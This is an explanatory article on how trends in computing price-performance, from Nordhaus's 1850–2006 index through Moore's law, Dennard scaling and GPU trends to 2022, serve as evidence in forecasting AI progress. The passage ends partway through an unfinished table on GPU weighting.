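# Trends in computing cost and performance as evidence of AI progress

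## Why forecasters turned to computing trends

Computers have grown faster and cheaper for as long as people have built them, and engineers have kept records of how much. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) treat those records as evidence about when machines might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to match people across most intellectual work. AI programs that use more computation have tended to do better, so a long trend in the price of computation may help predict where AI is heading. The longest record of that price is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, in which the economist William Nordhaus (2007) tracked it from hand calculation in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006.

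### Forecasts by expert judgement

AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the surveys for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of its text, and the authors checked it. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but for the full automation of labour they gave even odds by 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to deployment, since businesses would also have to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for adoption to take. The forecasts also changed quickly, as a survey only a year earlier had produced dates of 2060 and 2164.

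Older predictions also disagree. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), collected 95 dated predictions of AI and found that the experts contradicted one another considerably. They also reported, mistakenly, that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date, which they had apparently read as a record of who was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. In a new tally by Armstrong, 54 percent of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI fell between 10 and 25 years ahead, against 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people outside both fields and outside futurism. Armstrong called the data "incredibly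 sparse". On these numbers, the specialists differ from outsiders mainly in being more optimistic, which does not show that they are more accurate. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives a plausible reason for the difference, which is that optimists are more likely to enter the field and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The same page rates AI predictions as less reliable than many other kinds, though still fairly informative.

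There is a deeper difficulty than bias, which is that nobody has an agreed unit for progress toward human-level AI. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, judged most past forecasts "not very effective" and suggested that vague targets were partly to blame. Their counterexample is chess. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the best human player in 1997. Chess had a rating scale that everyone accepted, so there was a line to extend. (It was also a forecast only two years ahead, which makes it a modest triumph.)

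Experience of this kind led forecasters to turn to quantitative methods. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in case studies of five famous AI predictions, concluded that models did better than expert judgement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a small panel of forecasting specialists which methods deserved priority, and the panel considered statistical methods more promising, with judgement as a useful supplement. Statistical methods need a long, regular series of data, which was available for computer hardware.

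### The argument from hardware to AI

To get from a price series to a forecast of AI, a forecaster has to accept three claims:

1. Computation gets cheaper at a steady rate.
2. Cheaper computation leads people to use more of it for AI.
3. More computation yields more capable AI.

Only the claim about price rests on direct measurement. Anyone can run a fixed program on a machine, time it, and look up what the machine cost. Nordhaus counted this as an advantage over most economic statistics, because computer power can be "measured directly rather than by taking dollar values and applying price deflators". The analyst must still use judgement in choosing which tasks to time, and that choice can affect the result. Two commercial tests of the same 30 personal computers in 1998 and 1999 gave yearly improvements of 38 and 24 percent. The record since 1945 gives only weak support to the claim that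 the rate is steady, as the arithmetic below will show.

Analysts can estimate how much computation a developer used for a model, but they can only infer that falling prices led to that use. Nordhaus estimated that the computer power available per hour of work in the United States rose about a thousand-trillionfold between 1900 and 2005, while its price collapsed. That fits the inference well, but the total covers all computing, including payrolls and e-mail. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading AI models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Even in the best decade of Nordhaus's record, the computation a dollar could buy only about doubled each year. Cheaper hardware at that pace would explain less than half of the yearly growth, and larger budgets have to make up much of the rest. A forecaster who extends the trend is therefore predicting how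 much investors will spend as well as what engineers can build.

The best support for using computing trends to forecast capability comes from scaling laws, the finding that a model's error in predicting its data falls by a consistent fraction each time its developers double a key input such as computation. This pattern has held over a very wide range, but it concerns prediction error, and Sarma and colleagues say it is unclear how such measures relate to general intelligence. Similarly, some forecasts take the brain's computing capacity as their target, but nobody has shown that a computer with that capacity would have the brain's abilities.

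The hardware evidence is "objective" in a limited sense. Two analysts with opposite views of AI can agree on how many operations a dollar buys, whereas survey respondents cannot agree on what "high-level machine intelligence" means. The analysts can still disagree by decades about when those operations will produce a given AI capability.

### Units of computation

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. A machine that sustains 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 100 days performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in total. Writers often confuse the two, and the common spelling "FLOPS" adds to the confusion. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe the computation used in training as operations per second in a footnote, although it is a total number of operations.

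Price-performance is the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, usually measured in FLOP/s per dollar. Its trend can differ considerably from the trend in speed. IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer had a list price of $50 million in 2002 and ran at 1,700 billion FLOP/s, or roughly $30,000 per billion FLOP/s. Nordhaus estimated that a 2004 Dell personal computer, though far slower, cost about one thirty-fourth as much per billion FLOP/s. Record-breaking machines show what a government or large company can do, but they are a poor guide to the cost of computation.

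Any figure in FLOP/s also depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Thirty-two bits can hold a nine-digit whole number, while 16 bits hold about five digits. The same chip can perform more operations per second with fewer bits, so a manufacturer can advertise a higher speed by using lower precision. Comparing two chips therefore means little unless the precision is the same.

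AI developers use computation both to train a model and to run it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its data, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time it answers a question or carries out a task. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time somebody uses it.

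AI progress also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It can improve even when the hardware doesn't change. Forecasters often multiply the amount of physical computation by the gain in algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute. This gain is one reason AI can advance faster than the chips it runs on, and hardware price trends don't include it.

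### What Moore's law states

The hardware trend is widely known as Moore's law. According to Intel's *Press Kit*, the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubles every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Strictly, the law is about the number of transistors on a chip rather than speed or price.

The original version of Moore's law, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), was narrower still and described only the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but past a certain point more chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again. Moore put the cheapest number at 50 in 1965, observed that it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected 65,000 for 1975.

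In 1965, Gordon Moore treated cost and speed separately. He expected the chip with the lowest cost per component to go from 50 components to about 1,000 by 1970, a twentyfold rise, but the cost per component to fall only tenfold. He noted that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit of area, but he didn't predict how quickly speed would increase.

Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the sources of a 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design that wasted less of the surface. He thought that source was nearly exhausted, with perhaps another factor of four to come, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.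 Because he considered the causes of growth, he anticipated a slowdown that extrapolating the curve alone would have missed.

Moore's law is often quoted as a doubling every 18 months, and Nordhaus attributes that figure to Moore's revision, but the 1975 paper gives two years. Over 20 years, doubling every two years multiplies the number of components on a chip by about 1,000, while doubling every 18 months multiplies it by about 10,000. Nordhaus also describes the law in terms of transistors per square inch, which would leave out the gains from larger chips. He is still right on his main point, which is that computer performance differs from chip density and grew faster between 1982 and 2001.

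Moore's law is not quite a law of nature. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Moore had tracked several quantities, including cost per transistor, number of pins and logic speed, before it became clear that transistors per chip followed a neat curve. The Semiconductor Industry Association later added the curve to its formal roadmap. After that, the trend was regular partly because companies worked to meet it.

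### Converting growth rates

Sources report the same growth in several forms, and a careless reader can easily misstate it by a large factor. Nordhaus uses logarithmic rates, which are yearly changes in the natural logarithm of a quantity. A logarithmic rate of *g* means that the quantity is multiplied each year by *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *g*. The doubling time in years is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by *g*.

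Take his figure for the period from 1995, a rate of 0.608 a year:

- yearly factor: *e*<sup>0.608</sup> = 1.84
- doubling time: 0.693 / 0.608 = 1.14 years, or a little under 14 months

Computation per dollar therefore rose by 84 percent a year, although the table gives 60.8 percent. The price of a fixed amount of computation fell by about 46 percent a year (1 / 1.84 ≈ 0.54).

Rapid progress in computing always sounds slower when stated as a percentage fall in price than as a percentage rise in computation per dollar. If the price of a computation drops by 50 percent in a year, a dollar buys twice as much, so computation per dollar rises by 100 percent. The price can never fall by more than 100 percent, however much computation per dollar rises. Logarithmic rates remove this asymmetry. In this example, the price changes by −0.693 and computation per dollar by +0.693.

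Writers often don't specify whether a growth rate is logarithmic or ordinary. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* reports that the number of transistors on logic chips grew 34 percent a year, from 2,300 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000. At an ordinary rate of 34 percent, the number would have reached only about 11 million. The figure is correct as a logarithmic rate, which is equivalent to an ordinary rate of 40 percent and a doubling time of almost exactly two years, as Moore had expected.

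The price trend has been far from steady. Between 1945 and 2006, Nordhaus's rates for successive periods of about a decade ranged from roughly 0.22, at which computation per dollar takes more than three years to double, to 0.74, at which it takes about 11 months. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the trend of the previous ten years would have badly underestimated growth over the next ten.

### Trend extrapolation in 2026

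Forecasters in 2026 seldom extend the hardware trend alone. In compute-centric models, as Sarma and colleagues describe them, they project how much computation developers will have and estimate when it will reach the amount AGI might require. The best-known example, published by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020, gave a median date of about 2050. Analysts who put newer trend data into similar models got central estimates around 2030. Forecasters base the projection on trends in hardware, spending and algorithms, but the requirement is a guess that depends on expert judgement, and modest changes to it can move the answer by decades.

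Other groups extrapolate measures of AI itself. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks training compute, benchmark scores and algorithmic efficiency. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tracks the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 that horizon doubled about every seven months, and Sarma and colleagues note signs that its growth has since sped up. Forecasters can extrapolate this trend without knowing chip prices because it is measured in human working time.

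## Nordhaus's measurement of computing from 1850 to 2006

For his 2007 study, Nordhaus gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from a clerk with pencil and paper to the Dell personal computers of 2006, and calculated the cost of a fixed amount of computation on each. Earlier economists had tracked computer prices back only to about 1953, so his main contribution was extending the record back another century.

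### Rating machines by the tasks they perform

A computer's price covers a processor, memory, a disk, a box and much else. Nordhaus therefore measured the whole machine by how many times a second it could perform a standard bundle of tasks. He called this rate computer power and set it to 1 for calculation by hand. A person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has roughly one unit of it. That person performs seven "computations" in the time it takes to do one addition.

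An ideal index would cover every use of computers, weighted by its economic value in each year. Nobody kept the records this would require, so Nordhaus joined together several cruder measures, each suited to the machines of its time.

To join two measures, an analyst needs machines that have a score on both. If a typical machine scores 50 on an old test and 100 on its replacement, doubling all the old scores puts them on the new scale. In *The Progress of Computing* (2002), an earlier version of the study, Nordhaus multiplied one set of postwar ratings by 22.74 for this purpose, the average ratio after he excluded outliers. An error in such a factor shifts every converted score, so it matters far more than an error about a single machine.

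### The measures in the chain

Before the Second World War, almost all commercial calculating machines did only addition. Nordhaus compared them by how long they took to add numbers of the same length, and assumed that a machine without multiplication would multiply by repeated addition. Addition time is a fair measure of a machine used for keeping ledgers. It leaves out memory and the ability to follow a program, but this matters little for machines that had neither.

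**Moravec's formula.** The computer scientist Hans Moravec defined computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second. Nordhaus gives the formula as

computer power = (6 + log<sub>2</sub>(memory) + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

The top line estimates the information in one operation, in bits. Word length is the number of bits the machine handles at once. The bottom line is the average time for an operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. A person working with five-digit numbers has a word length of 16.6 bits, and Nordhaus assumes they have a working memory of 3.3 bits, or one decimal digit. The top line then comes to about 16 and the bottom line to about 16 seconds, which gives the expected computer power of 1.

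The formula is convenient because its inputs are available for virtually every computer since 1940. But it counts only addition and multiplication, and does not account for software. It also uses the logarithm of memory, so doubling a machine's memory adds only one bit to the numerator, even though the extra memory might let the machine run programs that it could not run before.

**Knight's formula.** In 1966 Kenneth Knight of RAND wanted a measure closer to actual use. According to Nordhaus, he recorded the mix of operations in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs on IBM computers, and used it to weight each machine's speeds. His formula also includes the time spent on input and output, which Moravec's omits. Nordhaus printed the formula with a square root in 2002 and without it in 2007, so quadrupling a machine's memory doubles its rating in the first version and quadruples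 it in the second.

Knight's ratings are still calculated from the manufacturers' timings. *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023) contrasts them with a benchmark such as Whetstone, which requires someone to run a program on the machine and record the result. The ratings are also hard to check, because Nordhaus could find no trace of Knight's underlying data. Knight's two articles appeared in a trade magazine that for decades only large libraries held, and *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) suggests that very few of the people who cite them have read them.

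A machine's speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) is its clock rate in megahertz divided by the number of clock cycles an instruction takes. A 10 MHz machine that needs two cycles per instruction runs at 5 MIPS. The measure is flawed because instructions differ. A division takes more work than an addition, and a machine with long words does more with each instruction. Nordhaus compared using MIPS to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute. The most careful studies avoided this problem by weighting instructions according to the records of computer centres, and he later thought those studies had probably come closest to the ideal index.

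By the 1980s the meaning of MIPS had changed. A rating of 10 MIPS now meant that a machine ran Dhrystone, a short test program from 1984, ten times as fast as Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX 11-780. On Nordhaus's scale, the VAX had about 150 million times the computing power of a person.

For the most recent machines, Nordhaus used tests from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body. The 2000 version contains 26 programs, including ones that compress files, play chess, recognise faces and simulate the forces between quarks. These are real programs doing substantial work, so they capture aspects of performance that no formula based on addition could. But the test gives every program equal weight, including those few households would run, such as the quark simulation. SPEC also revised the set every two or three years, so more versions had to be linked to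 form a continuous series.

### From speed to cost

To convert a machine's speed into a cost per computation, Nordhaus estimated the yearly cost of owning and running the machine and divided it by the number of computations it could perform in a year. He counted 10 percent of the purchase price as interest (after inflation) and another 10 percent as depreciation, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, roughly the hours of a full-time job.

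cost per computation = (0.20 × price + yearly operating cost) / (2,000 × 3,600 × computer power)

Take an invented machine that costs $1,000 and has a computer power of one trillion:

- yearly capital cost: 0.20 × $1,000 = $200
- seconds of use: 2,000 × 3,600 = 7.2 million
- capital cost per second: $200 / 7.2 million = $0.000028
- computations per second: one trillion, or a million million
- capital cost per million computations: $0.000028 / 1,000,000 = $2.8 × 10<sup>−11</sup>

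Operating costs come on top, and they can be the larger part. In the list of machines that Nordhaus published in 2002, capital accounts for nearly four fifths of the cost of computation on the IBM PC of 1981, but for little more than a third on a cheap Dell of 2002. (The text of that version puts depreciation at 20 percent, but the capital costs in its list fit the 10 percent of the later version.)

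A depreciation rate of 10 percent is too low for a modern computer. When the price of computation falls by almost half in a year, the resale value of a year-old machine should fall about as far, because new machines do the same work for that much less. Using 46 percent instead would make capital 2.8 times as expensive, which is equivalent to less than two years of progress at the pace of improvement after 1995. Nordhaus defended all of his cost assumptions in a similar way. The defence is good for the long-run trend, but the level of cost in any single year is much less certain.

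### The gain since 1850 and the break around 1944

Nordhaus measured the improvement from hand calculation to 2006 in three ways:

| Measure | Improvement | Yearly growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer power | 2.05 trillion-fold | 18.3% |
| Computation per inflation-adjusted dollar | 7.1 trillion-fold | 19.1% |
| Computation for the price of an hour's labour | 73 trillion-fold | 20.6% |

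Nordhaus's abstract gives a range of 1.7 to 76 trillion for what seem to be the same quantities, with no explanation of the difference. The labour figure is about ten times the dollar figure because wages rose about tenfold after inflation. A million computations by hand take 278 hours at one per second, so his cost of $458 for them, in 2006 prices, implies that a clerk earned about $1.65 an hour.

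The average rates combine slow progress before the Second World War with faster progress after it. Before the war, the best machines were ten to 100 times as fast as a person. In Nordhaus's regression, the cost of computation fell by 0.6 percent a year in this period, but the margin of error includes zero. A simpler comparison of typical machines in successive periods gives gains of around 3 percent a year, which he thought was close to the average for the whole economy. A statistical test put the most likely date for the change of trend at 1944, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well. By then engineers were replacing gears with relays and vacuum tubes, and the idea of a stored program followed in 1945.

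After the break, the cost fell by an average of about 45 percent a year, again as a logarithmic rate. The regression gives these figures by period, with doubling times and total gains calculated from them:

| Period | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Doubling time of computation per dollar | Gain over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 18 months | 90-fold |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 20 months | 70-fold |
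| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 23 months | 38-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 39 months | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 11 months | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 14 months | 800-fold |

Electricity, which people often compare with computing, fell in price by 6 percent a year relative to wages over its first half-century, while the price of computation fell by 47 percent a year over the six decades after the Second World War. Nordhaus knew of no other good or service with a record like computing's.

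In the regression, the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are far too large to be chance. The slowdown after 1975 is borderline. The slowdown after 1995, from 74 to 61 percent, is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it might be chance.

In Nordhaus's data, growth was slow until the Second World War and extremely fast after it. An appendix to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) instead describes computer performance as growing exponentially over the entire 20th century, which suggests one continuous process. A forecaster who fitted a single curve to all 156 years would expect computation per dollar to double about every three and a half years, which is less than half the actual pace since 1945.

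The record also weakens the connection between computing progress and Moore's law. Nordhaus found that the cost of computation fell by 37 percent a year between 1945 and 1980, and that the fast decline was well under way before anyone built an integrated circuit. From 1982 to 2001, computer power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than his version of Moore's law. If progress continued through the changes from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to chips, a limit on transistors per chip need not end it. However, he observed that the gains of the last three decades came from refining a single design, the microprocessor running a stored program, so the later record contains no change like those earlier ones.

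The abstract of Nordhaus's first version, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), put growth since 1940 at 55 percent a year. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* still presents this result to AI forecasters, as a tenfold gain roughly every five years. The figure nearly agrees with the 45 percent in the 2007 version, which is a logarithmic rate equivalent to an ordinary rate of 57 percent.

### The slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s

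Nordhaus could not explain why progress slowed in the middle of the postwar period or say exactly when it did. His regression puts the worst of the slowdown between 1975 and 1985, but his comparison of typical machines shows costs already falling more slowly from the 1960s to the 1970s.

The arrival of small computers explains part of the pattern. The median machine of the 1980s was only twice as fast as the median machine of the 1970s, because home and office computers had joined the mainframes in the sample. Small machines also did not make computation cheaper at first, as Nordhaus's list from 2002 shows. The Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 cost about 7,700 times as much as the Apple II of 1977 and had 7,500 times its computer power, so the two cost about the same per unit of computer power.

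The slowdown may also come partly from the measurement. Around 1980 the list switches from the formulas of Moravec and Knight to ratings relative to the VAX 11-780. The VAX should by definition have a rating of 1 in the units of that version, but the list rates it with the older formulas and gives it 6.4, while a later and faster model, rated on the new scale, gets 1.7. If the formulas overrated other machines of the 1970s to the same extent, the switch alone would lower measured progress over one decade by nearly 19 percentage points a year, which is most of the shortfall. One machine is not enough evidence to establish this, and Nordhaus revised his data before 2007, so he may have removed the flaw. Still, the slowest decade in the record falls where the measurement method changes, so it may not show that hardware progress can stall for ten years.

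### Checks on the index

Nordhaus tested directly whether errors had built up over so many joins. A colleague ran a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds on a 1.7 GHz Dell. Nordhaus used these times and Moravec's formula to calculate that the machine had 4.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> times the power of a person. The chained index gave 4.1 × 10<sup>11</sup>. He concluded that the chain had not drifted in any obvious way.

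The match may be less close than it looks. With the memory and word length that the 2002 list gives for a 1.7 GHz Dell, the printed formula and times yield only about 1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>, roughly a third of Nordhaus's figure. He may have used details that he didn't print. Even a threefold error would be small compared with a gain of several hundred billion, and spread over 150 years it would change the growth rate by less than one percentage point. The test also covers only arithmetic, so it shows that addition and multiplication improved about as much as the index implies, but not whether the machine was equally good at everything else.

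For recent machines, Nordhaus could compare whole benchmarks. The two commercial tests that gave different results for the same 30 computers covered only 11 months, with standard errors of around 20 percentage points, so neither result means much. The publishers could not explain the discrepancy when Nordhaus asked about it. His ten-year comparison is more informative. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar rose by 62 percent a year on his own index and by 52 percent on WorldBench, which times ordinary office programs, with margins of error of only two or three points. After a decade, a gap of ten points a year leaves one index 2.7 times as high as the other. Both show extremely fast progress, but a forecaster can't tell from them whether computation per dollar doubles every 13 months or every 16.

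The choice of tasks could bias the series in either direction. A modern computer can do things that were impossible at any price in 1900, so an index built around today's tasks would have fallen faster. An index built around addition alone would have fallen at about the same rate as Nordhaus's. In 2007 Nordhaus concluded that his figures probably understate the decline. In 2002 he had argued this only for the period up to 1990, because disagreement between later benchmarks made him doubt it for the following decade. The index also leaves out the cost and benefits of software, which is a large part of what makes a modern computer useful.

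Nordhaus emphasised that the early data are rough. He found information on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates for the same machine differed by as much as a factor of three. His figure for the speed of a clerk comes partly from a 1909 booklet by the Burroughs Adding Machine Company, in which a clerk needs nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs. The booklet may understate the clerk's speed by hand, since the company was selling the machine. The speed of an abacus was even harder to estimate because few people use one any more. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator, finishing the addition in 75 seconds against 120. Nordhaus thought that ordinary users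 would gain much less from an abacus, and estimated that the lowest grade of licensed user was only about 10 percent faster than someone with pencil and paper.

Costs remained uncertain for some years after the war. Nordhaus could establish only that EDSAC, a computer built at Cambridge in 1949, cost between £2,500 and a million dollars, and he settled on $100,000. For the Z1, a German machine from 1938, he used the cost of rebuilding it in 1989. Errors of this size make the prewar trend very hard to measure, but they can't account for the break in the trend, because the cost of computation fell more than six-thousandfold in the first two decades after it.

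### Comparison with official price indexes

Government statisticians also track the price of computers, and their indexes fall much more slowly. They mostly use the hedonic method, which treats a computer as a bundle of features. They use the prices of many models to estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, such as clock speed, memory or disk size, and then remove the part of any price change that reflects better features, which leaves the change in price for constant quality.

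All of the following rates, from Nordhaus, are relative to the general price level:

| Index | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Official index, computers and peripherals | 1969–2004 | 18.7% |
| Official index, personal computers and workstations | 1993–2004 | 31.2% |
| Official index, semiconductors | 1990–2004 | 50.5% |
| Nordhaus, computer power | 1969–2005 | 50.7% |
| Nordhaus, computer power | 1990–2002 | 57.5% |

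Nordhaus's text gives 23 percent where his table has 18.7. At logarithmic rates of 18.7 and 50.7 percent a year, prices fall about 700-fold and 50 million-fold over 35 years. That difference is too large for the two series to be measuring the same thing.

Nordhaus's first explanation is that official indexes measure the price of a computer's components, whereas his own measures the price of what it can do. The official regressions included clock speed and memory but no benchmark results. They are accurate only if the price of each component reflects its value to the user, which is doubtful in a market where new models carry a premium. The estimates also depend heavily on how economists set up the regression. In a study of personal computers that Nordhaus cites, the estimated yearly fall in price from 1989 to 1992 ranged from 9.7 to 36.6 percent.

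His second explanation, which he considered more important, is that computers now do much more than compute. In late 2005 an Intel processor cost $218 and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The other $591 paid for drives, ports, software and assembly, which get cheaper more slowly than processors. The semiconductor index fell nearly as fast as his own, which supports this explanation. His worked example helps less, because it accounts for only a small part of the gap. If a 1965 computer was all computation and a 2005 computer only a quarter computation, removing the extras changes the yearly price decline over those four decades from 45 percent to 48 percent. The effect would be larger if most of the extras arrived late in the period.

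The best evidence for the first explanation comes from Paul Chwelos, who estimated desktop computer prices in the 1990s using measured performance as one of the computers' features. He found that prices fell about 35 percent a year from 1990 to 1998. Nordhaus, who got 41 percent for the same years, called the results very similar. The results look further apart in the 2007 study, apparently in part because it gives Nordhaus's rate in logarithmic form but not Chwelos's. Most of the disagreement disappears when studies measure what the machine can do. The problem persisted in official statistics, though. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) describe a similar puzzle after the mid-2000s, when measured chip prices seemed to fall more slowly while performance kept rising.

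A hedonic index suits an economist who wants to know how much equipment, including ports and disks, businesses are getting for their money. The performance-based series is the better guide for people who need a very large amount of arithmetic, such as AI developers, because they care mainly about its cost.

### Computer power and economic welfare

Nordhaus warned against treating his estimate of a trillions-fold improvement in computing as a measure of how much better off people had become. As computation gets cheaper, people use it for less valuable things. A firm in 1950 would have used its computer only for work that justified the enormous cost, while the owner of a far more powerful machine today may leave it running a screensaver. He thought the value of an additional computation had probably fallen about as fast as its cost.

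The industry's small size also limited its effect on the economy. Faster progress in one kind of equipment helps the economy roughly in proportion to that equipment's share of all capital. Computers, software and office machines made up 0.1 percent of the US capital stock in 1945 and still only 2.3 percent in 2000, so the same yearly improvement helped the economy about 23 times as much in 2000 as in 1945. Nordhaus uses this to explain why such rapid progress had so little visible effect on general productivity until the late 20th century.

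## The cost of computing since 2006

Nordhaus's record ends in 2006, about when ordinary processors stopped improving at the pace he had measured. Computation has kept getting cheaper since then, but mainly for work that a chip can split into many parts and do at once. AI is work of that kind, so the trend for specialised chips now matters most to AI forecasters. Estimates of its rate range from about 20 to 50 percent a year.

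### Ordinary processors from 2000 to 2022

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's series to 2022. They measured performance with SPEC scores, as he had for his most recent machines. But they used the price of the processor alone, whereas he used the price of the whole computer, so the two series are not exactly comparable.

SPEC publishes speed scores, which measure how quickly a machine finishes one task, and rate scores, which measure how many tasks it finishes in a given time when it runs several at once. The difference became important around 2005, as manufacturers put more processors, called cores, on each chip. Eight cores can finish up to eight times as many tasks in an hour as one core, without finishing any single task sooner.

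Coyle and Hampton had to link three versions of the tests, from 2000, 2006 and 2017. For example, a Cisco server scored 83 on one of the 2006 tests and 9.86 on its 2017 replacement, so they multiplied all the 2017 scores on that test by 8.4. A link based on one machine is less reliable than an average over many, which Nordhaus had used for one of his links. The prices are also rough. Some come from archived listings that seem to originate on Amazon and eBay. For a machine with several chips, Coyle and Hampton multiplied the price of a single chip by the number of chips, which probably overstates the cost.

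They then fitted a trend whose slope could change in 2005 and again in 2015. Their tables label the results as percentages, but the figures are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100, so they need converting. For 2000 to 2005 the average rate is 19.5:

- yearly factor: 10<sup>0.195</sup> = 1.57
- doubling time: 0.301 / 0.195 = 1.5 years

Computation per dollar therefore grew by 57 percent a year, not 19.5 percent. The other rates convert to these yearly factors, where 1.00 would mean no change:

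| Test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number programs, rate | 1.80 | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| Whole-number programs, speed | 1.29 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Floating-point programs, rate | 1.82 | 1.27 | 1.10 |
| Floating-point programs, speed | 1.43 | 1.21 | 0.87 |
| Average of the four | 1.57 | 1.23 | 1.03 |
| Official price index for chips | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

("Floating-point" programs work with fractional numbers, as in weather forecasting.)

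In the early 2000s the two rate tests gave almost the same growth as Nordhaus's 1.84 for the years from 1995, good evidence that the new series measures much the same thing. Coyle and Hampton's abstract places the slowdown in the mid-2010s, "but not earlier", although their regression also shows one after 2005, when growth fell by more than half. On three of the four tests, that fall is too large to be chance.

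After 2015, computation per dollar grew by an average factor of only 1.03 a year, a rate at which it takes about 21 years to double. That average depends heavily on the floating-point speed test, on which a dollar bought 13 percent less computation each year. The other three tests average 1.09, which is still slow. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for machines good at floating-point arithmetic, partly from AI, had raised their price, and that the chip shortages after 2020 raised it further. If so, the technology did not get worse, and the measured slowdown partly reflects changes in demand.

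### Why ordinary processors slowed

For decades, engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without making the chip any hotter. Moore had noticed this in 1965, and engineers now call it Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. While it held, a chip's power use depended on its area and not on the number of transistors in that area. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt), the square of the voltage, and the clock rate, which is how often it can switch each second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 70 percent:

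- capacitance and voltage: 0.7 times as much
- clock rate: 1.4 times as fast
- power per transistor: 0.7 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> × 1.4 ≈ 0.5
- transistors per unit of area: 1 / 0.7<sup>2</sup> ≈ 2
- power per unit of area: 0.5 × 2 = 1, so no change

Dennard scaling ended because designers could not keep lowering the voltage. At very low voltages, a transistor no longer switches off properly and leaks current. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves power per transistor unchanged and doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Coyle and Hampton date the end of Dennard scaling to about 2004 and the stall in clock speeds to shortly afterwards.

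Designers still had more transistors with each generation, and they used many of them for extra cores. This fits the SPEC results, in which growth in single-task speed slowed from about 2005, while the number of tasks a machine could finish in a given time kept growing at roughly its old pace for another ten years. Growth in computation per dollar slowed on both measures, which implies that buyers were paying more for the chips with more cores.

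Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be divided among them. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make the program run more than ten times as fast. Much ordinary software has this problem. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, mostly avoid it because they spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns gives a million results, and a chip can work out each of them without waiting for the others.

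### The weight given to GPUs

Graphics processing units (GPUs) were designed to draw video, but they suit machine learning because they contain many simple arithmetic units. Researchers began using them for it in growing numbers around 2010. Coyle and Hampton found that computation per dollar on GPUs grew by a factor of 1.39 a year from 2006 to 2015 and 1.21 a year from 2015 to 2022. Improvement slowed for GPUs too, but it was still far faster than for ordinary processors.

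Combining the two kinds of chip in one index requires knowing how much computing each does, and nobody has records of that. Coyle and Hampton therefore tried three assumptions. In two of them, GPUs do 1 percent of all computing in 2006 and their share then grows by either 10 or 30 percent a year. The third uses the share of GPUs in the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

| Assumption | GPU share at the end | Yearly factor, 2015–2022 |
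|---|---|---|
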